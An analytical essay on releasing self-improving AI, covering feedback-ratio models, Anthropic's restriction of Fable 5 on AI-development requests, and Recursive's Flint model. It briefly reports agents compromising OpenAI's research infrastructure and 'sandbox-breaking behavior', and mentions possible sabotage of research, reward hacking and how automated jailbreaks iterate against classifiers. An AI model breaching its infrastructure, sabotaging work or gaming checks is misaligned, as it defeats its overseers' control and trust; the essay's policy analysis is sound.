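# Limits on releasing self-improving AI systems, and what small-scale studies can show instead

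## What a self-improving AI system is, and what releasing one means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and the improved version carries out the next round. Parts of this process already happen inside AI companies, where models write code and run experiments that go into the next model. A company with a system that is good at this work has to decide whether to keep it internal, share it with a few partners, sell access to it, or let anyone download it. Unlike an ordinary product, the system is also a tool for making its own successor, so whoever receives it may also gain some of the ability to build one. The stakes depend on how far the process goes before the gains run out, and researchers have a lot of theory but little data about that.

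### From Good's argument to present use

The idea of a self-improving AI system goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

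The word "unquestionably" is doubtful. A machine may well design a better machine, but the argument leaves open how much better, and whether the next improvement will be as large. *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, supplies the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that, within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Chalmers also listed ways the thesis might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may be no better at design, or returns may diminish, so that a 10% increase yields 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after.

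Companies now use Good's idea in a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, AI speeds up human developers. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have used one generation of models to write code for the next for years. In the strong sense, AI designs its successor without people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses only the strong sense in *When AI builds itself* (2026), where it means a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It wrote in June 2026 that it did not yet have one. OpenAI made a similar distinction in *Research acceleration* (2026). By September it had what it calls an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled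 researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy.

Most existing work falls between the two senses. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers partly by how improvements are checked: by a person reviewing each change, by an automatic score that people audit, or not at all. Nearly all the papers use an audited automatic score and improve a system against a fixed outside test. Systems that also rewrite their own standard of "better" are rare. Chen and colleagues add that outsiders see work inside the leading companies only through what those companies publish, which makes the most advanced work hardest to survey.

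Neither sense settles whether progress accelerates. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply to Good that research with no people in it can still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. They prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. That could in principle happen while people still take part in the research.

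### What a developer can release

A self-improving system has several parts, and a developer can release one and keep another. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy of them can run and retrain it. The harness is the code around the model that controls its search, memory, tools and checks. An agent can read and edit its own harness, which Chen and colleagues consider the most concrete form of an AI rewriting itself. The research loop is the automated cycle that proposes a change to an AI system, tests it, and keeps it if it scores better. The training method is the data, objectives and order of steps that turned an untrained network into the model.

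Findings about what works are the least tangible part and the easiest to pass on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and correcting the balance between model size and amount of data for a given compute budget. A competent laboratory could apply either after reading about it, without the original code or weights.

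What recipients can do also depends on which part is released. Releasing the weights gives them the result of the improvement so far. They can use a released research loop to continue the improvement, but they still need a capable model and the compute to run it. If the harness works only with a model that another company hosts, that company still controls the model after the harness is published.

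### Forms of release, and which ones a developer can reverse

The most closed option is internal use, in which a developer uses a system it has not released. The developer can easily stop this use. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, shut down the service it used for training, and restored it under tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. But keeping an AI research system internal only partly holds it back, because it continues to work for its developer. Restricting one system can also shift the work to others. In August OpenAI imposed further security limits on its Astra model. Over the next week, the computing power for Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2%, while other models took up about 85% of the lost computing power.

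A developer can next admit selected partners, usually under contract, or offer a restricted hosted service, where customers send requests to a model that stays on machines the developer controls. Either way, the developer can still refuse certain uses or close accounts, and a government can order it to cut off access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. Customers who lose access keep what they already have, such as code the model wrote for them or a method they learned from it.

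Once a developer releases open weights, which anyone may download, it can no longer shut the system off or recall it, though it can withhold the next version. A user who retrains the model may remove its restrictions. Full publication also releases the harness, the research loop, the training method and the findings, which nobody can withdraw either.

A developer can always release more of a system later but can hardly take back what it has already released, which is a reasonable argument for waiting. However, outsiders cannot check what a withheld system does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper on policy for automated AI research, lists visibility into this work inside the leading companies as the first of its priorities for policymakers.

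### The arithmetic of a ceiling

People set all of those limits. The capability ceiling is the level at which a self-improving process stops improving under stated conditions, such as a given model, compute budget and set of tasks. No one chooses this limit, though changing the conditions can change it. Publishing a research loop gives others less capability if the loop has a low ceiling.

Suppose the first round makes a system 10% better, and each later gain is 0.7 times the one before. The rounds add 10%, 7%, 4.9%, 3.4% and so on. Compounded, these gains bring the system towards a limit of about 1.38 times its starting level, with most of the improvement in the first five rounds. If the ratio is 1, every round adds 10% and there is no ceiling, and if it is above 1, the percentage gain increases each round.

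| Each gain, as a multiple of the one before | Level after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.31 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 2.59 | 6.73 |
| 1.1 | 1.78 | 4.36 | 134 |

The ceiling is very sensitive to the ratio near 1. It is about 2.65 times the starting level at a ratio of 0.9 and about 7 times at 0.95, yet the two processes look almost the same after three rounds, so a short experiment with noisy scores could easily fail to distinguish them. The ceiling also depends on the ratio staying constant. If each gain is instead the first gain divided by the number of the round (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%), the gains keep shrinking but growth continues without a ceiling, though very slowly, so shrinking gains are weak evidence of a ceiling.

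A ratio per round also leaves out how long a round takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, where the ratio is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In Chicago in 1942 the ratio was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. With the same ratio and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the reactor as a simple example and does not claim that intelligence behaves the same way.

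### The formal condition

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the ratio out of three quantities:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is the recursive gain, the amount by which slightly better AI research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. χ is the share of that gain that survives review, testing, training and deployment and reaches the successor system. σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises. If *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, the result is 0.75, and a small improvement fades over later development cycles. If the result is above 1, the improvement grows. Cunningham and colleagues use economics to derive a closely related threshold, also 1.

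Burtsev's number and the ratio in the table fall on the same side of 1, at least when rounds take equal time and outside effort stays constant, but their values can differ. Burtsev's model also keeps human research going in the background, so progress continues even when his number is below 1. In a reference run with no feedback, AI reaches a threshold labelled artificial general intelligence after 24 years and one labelled superintelligence after 96. Weak feedback, below 1 throughout, shortens these times to about 21 and 74 years, and the strongest feedback he tried shortens them to 4.5 and 4.95 years. Burtsev picked the inputs to produce contrasting cases, and no direct measurements determine them, so the years mean little in themselves, but the runs do show that feedback too weak to sustain itself can still save decades.

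A ratio above 1 does not have to last. Burtsev assumes that any one research paradigm has a limit, and as capability approaches it, σ grows without bound and the ratio falls towards zero. A new architecture could raise the limit and start another episode, so we can infer little about the next paradigm from a ceiling found under the current one.

The part of the model most relevant to release covers several laboratories at once. Suppose two laboratories each score 0.7 from their own loop and gain another 0.4 from the other's work. Neither would cross the threshold alone, but together they reach 1.1, which is above it. In Burtsev's scenario of an open research community, the interval between the two thresholds is 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for closed laboratories, even though the open community puts in 20% less effort. Burtsev assumed strong sharing in this scenario, so the result shows that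 openness could shorten the interval but doesn't estimate by how much. The model also leaves out any benefit openness might have for safety research. Still, it gives a reason to be cautious about publishing findings even if no single system is dangerous.

### What someone would have to measure

A steep benchmark curve is not enough to determine the feedback ratio, because more compute and more researchers can produce fast progress even when the ratio is below 1. Burtsev lists five quantities that would help: the causal effect of better AI on later research productivity, the share of gains that reaches the successor, the length of a development cycle, the rate at which progress gets harder, and the transfer between organisations.

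Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by multiplying three terms: the algorithmic progress from a given growth in research effort, the increase in research effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from better algorithms. They estimate the first at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, and the third at about 6.5. The product then passes 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic staff reported that AI had multiplied their output by four, which is about 9% per point over 16 index points and gives a product of about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would lower the estimate, but they also think the effect per point has been rising, which an average since early 2025 would hide.

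Sceptics cite a different kind of evidence. Thompson and colleagues, cited in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion, found that exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. This is good reason for caution about returns to hardware, but it doesn't determine the feedback ratio, which depends on how much research the extra capability then performs. Whether gains are linear depends on the scale of the score. The Epoch index also rises roughly in a straight line as compute multiplies, and the product that Cunningham and colleagues calculate is the same whichever scale is used for capability.

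Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research budgets that laboratories spend on running AI models as researchers. They want companies to publish this figure and to run randomised trials of what a more capable model adds to research. A cheaper substitute for experiments on bottlenecks is to ask research managers how much faster they would move with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

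Outsiders can also build a small loop, hold the model and compute fixed, and record the gain from each round. The AIDE² study did this with a research agent that rewrote its own code for eight days. Such a test measures the ratio only for one loop under one set of conditions. Its small scale may also bias the result, because efficiency gains seem to differ with model size. Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimates Cunningham and colleagues use, put the yearly gain in training efficiency at 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times at the frontier.

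## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable 5: a model held back, then released with limits on AI development work

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its strongest model to the public because the model was very good at finding software flaws, which could be used for hacking. In June it began selling access to a model of the same class, with a restriction meant to stop customers from using it to develop rival models. This restriction was about AI systems speeding up AI development, and Anthropic at first planned to enforce it without telling the people it affected.

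### From selected partners to general release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, describes how the company tested the model and what safeguards it added. Anthropic called the model its most capable to date but gave access only to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software, in a programme named Project Glasswing. These partners could use it to find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers found them. In its June launch post, Anthropic said it had hoped to offer the same abilities to all its users eventually, once safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

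That post, dated 9 June, announced Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. The two have the same weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Mythos 5 is modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. Anthropic made Fable fit for sale by adding classifiers rather than by weakening the model. These classifiers are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering them. An older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in under three months Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version.

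In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It first published only a small version, then larger ones, and released the full weights that November. Anthropic offered Fable only as a hosted service, so it could still tighten or loosen the restrictions after release.

### What the restriction covered

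The launch post listed three areas in which Opus would answer instead of Fable: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic described a fourth restriction only in the system card, on page 13 of 319. It applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model). Anthropic's examples were building pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), building the infrastructure that spreads a training run over many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. A laboratory needs these to train a large model from scratch. Anthropic expected the restriction to have no effect on the vast majority of coding work.

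Anthropic rewrote the passage two days later, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the day after the launch, preserves the original in full. Anthropic estimated in the original that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would alter the request or the model, without users seeing it, to make the answer less useful for this kind of work.

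Anthropic said it introduced the restriction because it was concerned about speeding up AI development in general, though it was uncertain how severe that risk was. It was particularly worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but such terms mainly restrain people who intend to follow them. A technical restriction would also restrain people who don't. The original passage tied the restriction directly to recursive self-improvement by referring to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development", a phrase Anthropic left out of the revised passage.

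The percentages give little information about who would have been affected. Suppose, hypothetically, that one request in 10,000 is frontier development and the classifier catches all of these. If it also wrongly flags two in every 10,000 of the remaining requests, it flags about 0.03% of traffic, and two-thirds of those flags are false positives. Because frontier development is so rare in this example, most flags are wrong even though the classifier rarely makes mistakes. The effect on particular customers could also be much larger than the average. If all the flagged requests come from organisations that send 1% of traffic, the restriction affects about 3% of their requests, and these may well be the ones they care about most.

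### Why hide it?

Anthropic gave no reason for the secrecy in the passage that announced it. The most plausible one comes from *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, whose author opposed the policy. Many automated jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) send large numbers of differently worded requests, see which ones the classifier blocks, and refine the ones that get through. The UK AI Security Institute had recently published a method of this kind that worked against Anthropic's classifiers. The attacker learns exactly what failed from a visible block, but much less from an answer that is only somewhat worse than it could have been.

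The same essay has a good objection in a footnote. If hidden restrictions are harder to defeat, why did Anthropic not use them for hacking and biological weapons, where the danger is more immediate? Perhaps because they would also hurt legitimate users. A defender who asks Fable to check a program for security flaws and gets a deliberately poor search may conclude that the program is safe. But a safety researcher who gets a deliberately poor answer about a training method could be misled in much the same way, so this reason also counts against hiding the AI development restriction.

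The secret also might not have held for long against a determined rival. One commenter on the essay expected a well-funded laboratory to study the pattern for a few hours and then treat degraded answers as refusals. Another replied that a laboratory that had never seen the unrestricted model would have nothing to compare the answers with. That seems right at the start, but a rival could give the same task to Opus 4.8 or another company's model and become suspicious if Fable did no better.

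There was also some evidence that the visible classifiers could work. Anthropic reported that over 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak of its cyber safeguards, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK institute made progress towards one in a short trial. These cybersecurity results may not carry over to AI development work, because a request to speed up a training run looks much more like ordinary engineering than a request to break into a server does.

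### The reversal

Researchers quickly reacted with anger. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and found it "shockingly hostile". Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make the restriction visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might now see more false positives.

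Anthropic described the replacement in its revised system card of 11 June. In the Claude apps, a flagged request goes to the latest Opus model, and the user is told which model answered. Programmers who use Fable through its API, the interface for sending requests from their own software, get a refusal that includes a category of reason, and can choose to have Opus answer automatically instead. Anthropic no longer applies the restriction secretly, but its examples of restricted work are unchanged. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop restricting this category of work altogether.

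One reader of the silent-safeguards essay soon encountered the new version. The reader was checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine learning paper, a task far removed from building a pretraining pipeline, when the system switched from Fable to Opus 4.8 and displayed a notice. The reader thought Opus 4.8's work was good and would not have noticed the switch without the notice. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that the classifier flagged some ordinary academic work and that a knowledgeable user could not always tell from the output that the model had changed.

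Two days after the reversal, all customers lost access to Fable for an unrelated reason. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way past the cyber safeguards, and on 12 June the US government responded with the export controls on Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. It restored Fable on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic maintained that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The episode is useful for judging visible safeguards because outsiders found a gap in one and Anthropic closed most of it in under three weeks.

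### Does it still apply?

It is unclear whether the restriction on AI development still applies to Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) attributes Fable's general availability to strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) says Fable's classifiers block those two kinds of work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the public and restricted versions differ mainly in these areas. The introduction to the system card for Fable 5.1, released between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, also has no counterpart to the June passage on new safeguards.

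This is only weak evidence that the restriction was removed. Anthropic's launch post in June also left it out, when it certainly existed, and a comparison of Fable with Mythos would not reveal a restriction that applied to both.

### The case for restricting AI development work

Most of the anger in June was about the secrecy, and there is a reasonable argument for a visible restriction. If strong models speed up the making of stronger ones, selling such a model to everyone helps other developers make stronger models faster, including developers who take fewer precautions. In terms of Burtsev's model, the restriction blocks one route by which gains pass between laboratories, and so lowers their combined feedback.

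The restriction was also mild compared with what Anthropic had done in April. A reader of the silent-safeguards essay observed that people judge such a release by what they compare it with. Fable disappointed AI researchers when compared with an ordinary release, but it was an improvement over no release at all. A flagged user still got an answer from Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best generally available model until that week, so the user lost only whatever advantage Fable had over Opus 4.8 on that request. Anthropic could also remove the restriction later if it proved pointless.

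A critic could reply that Anthropic did not think the model was especially good at AI research. In the same system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the company's AI research threshold, the level of help with AI development at which its safety policy requires extra safeguards. Staff had used the model extensively and did not find it close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic also did not see AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. Outside testing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was consistent with this.

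The two positions are compatible, because a model can fall well short of doubling the pace of research at a leading company and still considerably help a laboratory that is behind. However, the finding means the restriction was a precaution against something Anthropic expected but had not measured.

A more serious weakness is that the restriction did little to slow the companies nearest the frontier, which could use their own best models for the same work. It was a greater obstacle for laboratories and universities without a model of that strength. That may be what Anthropic wanted, since its stated worry was about developers with weaker safeguards, but a developer that is behind is not necessarily careless. The effect would also fade as soon as another company sold a comparable model without the restriction, so at best it delayed some of the developers who were following.

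### Research and trust

Much work on AI safety resembles frontier development. Researchers who change a model's training data to make it safer, or who study its internal workings, use many of the same tools as those who want to make it more capable. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the author's friends in safety research could tell whether their work would trigger the hidden restriction, which made them very hesitant to use Fable. This is evidence that researchers were worried on the first day, not that research was lost, but the worry was rational because even a researcher whose requests never triggered the restriction had no way to know that.

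The secrecy would also have kept outsiders from reliably measuring how well Fable can carry out AI research, which they badly need to know. If a university group had tested the model and got a poor result, it couldn't have told whether the model was weak or Anthropic had weakened it for the test. With a visible fallback, the group can at least count the flagged requests and exclude them.

In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, his Interconnects article against the policy, Lambert calls a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". The word usually describes a model with the wrong goals, whereas this model would have been doing what its developer intended. But a user would find it hard to tell the difference, because in either case the model appears to be trying its best when it isn't.

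The hidden restriction would also have made it harder to detect one of the ways Anthropic said its models might cause serious harm, which was a misaligned model undermining research at other AI developers. A developer who noticed Fable doing unusually poor work on a training system could not have known whether the model was sabotaging the work or Anthropic was restricting it, so reports of real sabotage would have been easier to dismiss.

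Visible safeguards are also easier to correct, because annoyed users complain and the developer can respond. On 10 June a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus, but by the time the article appeared, Fable answered the question normally. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and according to Help Net Security the company considers its safeguards just as robust. Complaints may not have caused all of these changes, but users cannot report false positives they do not know about. Hidden safeguards could also have expanded over time, and outsiders would have noticed at most a vague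 decline in quality.

Lambert had asked in his article why Anthropic did not simply use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did in other areas. Anthropic then did so. In a note added to Interconnects on 11 June, Lambert gave the company credit for the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust. This seems fair, because a developer that has announced one hidden restriction and withdrawn it under pressure could introduce another without announcing it, and users would have to take its word that it had not.

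### Commercial interest and the concentration of power

Lambert also thought that the restriction had more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety. Anthropic did have a commercial interest in it, and its system card calls the original version "competitive use safeguards". In November, ahead of a public share sale, co-founder Tom Brown told investors that what the company calls compute multipliers are "a competitive advantage for us that's hard to replicate" (transcript in Willison, 2026). These are research findings that let Anthropic train an equally good model with less computing power. A fourfold multiplier, for example, cuts 100 units to 25. Brown added that the multipliers build on one another, and that Claude should eventually find them by itself, faster and faster.

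The work that Anthropic restricted for safety reasons in June was close to the work it presented as a business advantage in November. The safety reason may still be sincere. A company would have restricted the same requests whether it feared its rivals' carelessness or merely wanted to stay ahead, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of motive.

Anthropic said it was concerned about developers without comparable safeguards, but its classifiers screen requests by topic, so a developer with better safeguards than Anthropic's would be treated the same as a reckless one. For cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic announced programmes that would let approved organisations use the model with fewer restrictions. It announced none for AI research, although university groups and safety organisations would have been obvious candidates. Checking another company's safeguards is harder than checking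 that somebody works at a hospital, but Anthropic would probably have made some attempt if it had designed the restriction purely around safety.

A related objection is that withholding concentrates power, whatever the motive. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that a small group at one company decided overnight, with no outside say, to put AI research on a list with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also argues that if the best model really does speed up AI development, a company that keeps this use to itself makes it harder for other laboratories, academics and open-source developers to catch up. How much harder depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. If gains run out quickly, the others catch up a little later, but if gains compound, a few months of exclusive use could turn into a lasting lead. Anthropic's caution and its critics' concern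 about a lasting lead therefore both assume that gains compound, and evidence of a low capability ceiling would weaken both.

Wide access also spreads the capability to people who may misuse it. Lambert favors a strong ecosystem of open models, which no company can quietly weaken, although companies also can't repair the models' safeguards after release.

### Howard's counterproposal

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. In a thread on X that Willison reproduced on 10 June, he argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, and no dangerous imbalance of power would arise. Anthropic was doing the opposite by using its best model for frontier research and limiting everyone else. Howard himself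 would rather open up recursive self-improvement as widely as possible than slow it. His proposal is addressed to people who say they want to slow it, and Anthropic is an obvious target because it has called for the world to have an option to pause.

The frontier could keep moving under this rule, so the claim that it would stop "by definition" is wrong. Suppose laboratory A has a model that scores 100 and laboratory B has one that scores 95. B uses A's model in its research and produces a model that scores 103. B must stop using its new model for frontier work, but A may start using it and might reach 106, so the laboratories would take turns in the lead. A could also keep working on the frontier in the meantime with its human researchers and its second-best model. The rule freezes the frontier only if the followers can catch up with the leader but never overtake it, and there is no reason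 to expect that. The rule might even speed up progress, because it gives every laboratory but one a better research tool than it had before.

The rule would also be hard to enforce. Outsiders cannot see how a company uses its models internally, and a company could avoid the rule by never submitting its best model to a ranking. Unless the rule covered unreleased models, it would encourage the secrecy that Howard objects to.

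His argument about power is much stronger. His rule would stop the leading company from using its best model to extend its lead, and the others would close the gap. It would also make a company that warns about self-improvement bear some of the burden of slowing it, whereas Anthropic's restriction put that burden on its customers.

Someone who mainly wants to slow frontier AI development should prefer a third arrangement, in which the company applies the same limits to its own staff as to everyone else. It would fall behind rivals that did not do the same, so few companies would try it alone for long. But Anthropic could try it on a small scale by sending the flagged requests of some randomly chosen research teams to the older model for a month, as it does for customers, and publishing how much slower those teams became. This would be the kind of randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues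 want companies to run, and it would give outsiders a first estimate of how much AI development the restriction prevents.

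## Recursive's Flint: a small model published, and the system that helped build it

In October 2026 the startup Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive) published a coding model named Flint for anyone to download and use as they liked. It did not publish the automated research system that had helped build Flint and could be used to build the next model. Anthropic, by contrast, had sold access to a strong, much larger model and restricted one kind of use.

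Recursive wants to build AI that improves itself. Investors had put $650 million into the company at a valuation of $4.65 billion before it had published any concrete technical results, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, runs the company. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, is one of his co-founders.

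### A coding model for a laptop

Flint has 40 billion parameters, or weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that its network contains many blocks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Recursive's *Introducing Flint* gives the number of parameters active per token as 2.5 billion. Using so few parameters per token makes Flint fast, at more than 125 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro, but the computer still has to hold all 40 billion in memory. At 16 bits each, they would fill 80 gigabytes, more than most laptops have. Constantin (2026) reported in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* that, according to Socher, compression shrank the model by 71%, which would bring it down to about 23 gigabytes.

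Recursive says Flint beats other mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters on several coding benchmarks. It also warns that Flint may need more guidance than the larger closed models, and advises users to split complex work into smaller tasks with explicit instructions.

### What the Eureka Machine did

Recursive's research system, the Eureka Machine, runs a research loop, follows several lines of work at once, and combines the changes that look promising. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), published in June, reports the system's results on three public tasks. In one, the system had five minutes on a single chip to train a small language model. It lowered the error score from 0.9372 to 0.9109. Several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had produced the earlier record. In another task, the system cut a training run from 79.7 to 77.5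 seconds. Both are improvements of about 3% on tasks that many people had already worked hard on. The third task was to speed up kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip. The system closed 18% of the remaining gap to the estimated hardware limit.

Recursive tested the same system on a whole model, Flint, which it says a "small team of people and agents" built from scratch in under four months. For the architecture, the Eureka Machine started from a design with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and tried other sizes and arrangements of experts. The resulting design has 14% more total parameters but 17% fewer active ones. Recursive writes that this design was "projected" to give the best balance of speed and coding ability, so the system presumably extrapolated from smaller or shorter runs instead of training every candidate in full.

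After training, the Eureka Machine looked for ways to compress the model. It cut the output layer, which turns the network's final state into a choice of next token, to 4 bits, although developers often leave this layer at higher precision. This saves a lot because Flint has so few active parameters that the output layer makes up a large share of what the computer reads for each token. To recover the lost accuracy, the system added a stage in which the compressed model trains on its own earlier answers with the 16-bit version as teacher. That took nearly half as many training steps as Recursive's usual method, and the final model scored within 0.7 points of the uncompressed one. The Eureka Machine then wrote kernels for Apple and Nvidia chips. According to Constantin, Nvidia credits this code with a 55% speed-up on its own small desktop machines.

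Recursive says the system also contributed to the training data and training recipe. Unfortunately, it describes these contributions only in general terms, though data and recipe probably affect a model's capability more than compression or kernels do. The detailed examples mostly show that automated research can make a model cheaper to run.

### What people still did

Nobody outside the company can say how the people and the agents divided the work. Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA* (2026) reports that Socher told Wired AI had made and improved almost every aspect of the pipeline. In its post, the company makes the weaker claim that the Eureka Machine "helped develop nearly every part". That would be true even if the system had contributed only one useful suggestion at each stage.

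People very likely chose the goal, a fast coding model for laptops, and the benchmarks that defined success. They probably checked results too. In a July talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) said that his team had worked with Nvidia to make sure the record kernels involved no reward hacking. This fits Zitong Yang's comments to Der Spiegel that summer. Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, says in Schlak (2026), *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that models are not yet good enough at judging their own results.

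Recursive also has not reported how long the same team would have needed without the Eureka Machine, or with an ordinary coding assistant. Without such a comparison, we can infer little from "under four months" about how much the system speeds up research.

Socher would not call this full recursive self-improvement. In the July talk, he reserved that term for an AI that knows its own shortcomings, has access to everything from its training to its harness, and updates all of it in the next version. He calls improving some other, smaller model "auto research" and considers it a milestone towards that goal. Flint is auto research by his definition, because the Eureka Machine produced a coding model, not a better version of itself. Recursive's stated aim is a research process that improves with each model it produces.

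### What Recursive published and what it kept

| Part | What Recursive did |
|---|---|
| Weights | Published them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and changes |
| Code for running the model | Published an engine named rec, made for recent Macs |
| Account of the method | Explained architecture, compression and kernels; described data and training recipe only generally |
| Training data and training code | Announced no release |
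| Experiment logs | Announced none for Flint; published some outputs of the June benchmark runs |
| Eureka Machine | Announced no release |

Recursive gives no reason for keeping the Eureka Machine to itself. Safety may have played a part, but we shouldn't assume so, because there is an obvious commercial explanation. Investors valued the company at $4.65 billion, when it had no product, for its prospects of automating research, and the system that does this is presumably its main asset. In July, three months before Flint, Schlak found the founders guarded about how they were proceeding. Clune doesn't seem to object to publishing such systems in principle, since he earlier helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-rewriting agent that was released openly.

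### Does the product carry the power of the process?

Someone who downloads Flint gets the result of a search but not the system that ran it. They could still try to retrain Flint, use it to continue the search, or copy the methods Recursive described.

The first is easy to set up. An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement's *autoresearch* (2026) describes a free research loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that fits in three files. An agent edits a training script, trains a small model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the score improved. Flint could serve as the agent. It would be fast enough, since one chip can run at most 288 experiments a day and a laptop producing 125 tokens per second could write about 37,000 tokens for each. The quality of its ideas would probably be the problem, because a model that needs explicit instructions and small subtasks is poorly suited to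 a job that consists largely of deciding what to try next. The downloader could also put a larger open model in the same loop and would probably get further.

Still, Flint might be more capable than a first attempt suggests. Recursive later retrained it to format its commands the way coding harnesses expect, and the share of tasks it completed in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from 67% to 93.5%, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Code gratis e senza cloud*. Most of the earlier failures apparently happened because the model's commands didn't fit the tool, not because it couldn't do the tasks.

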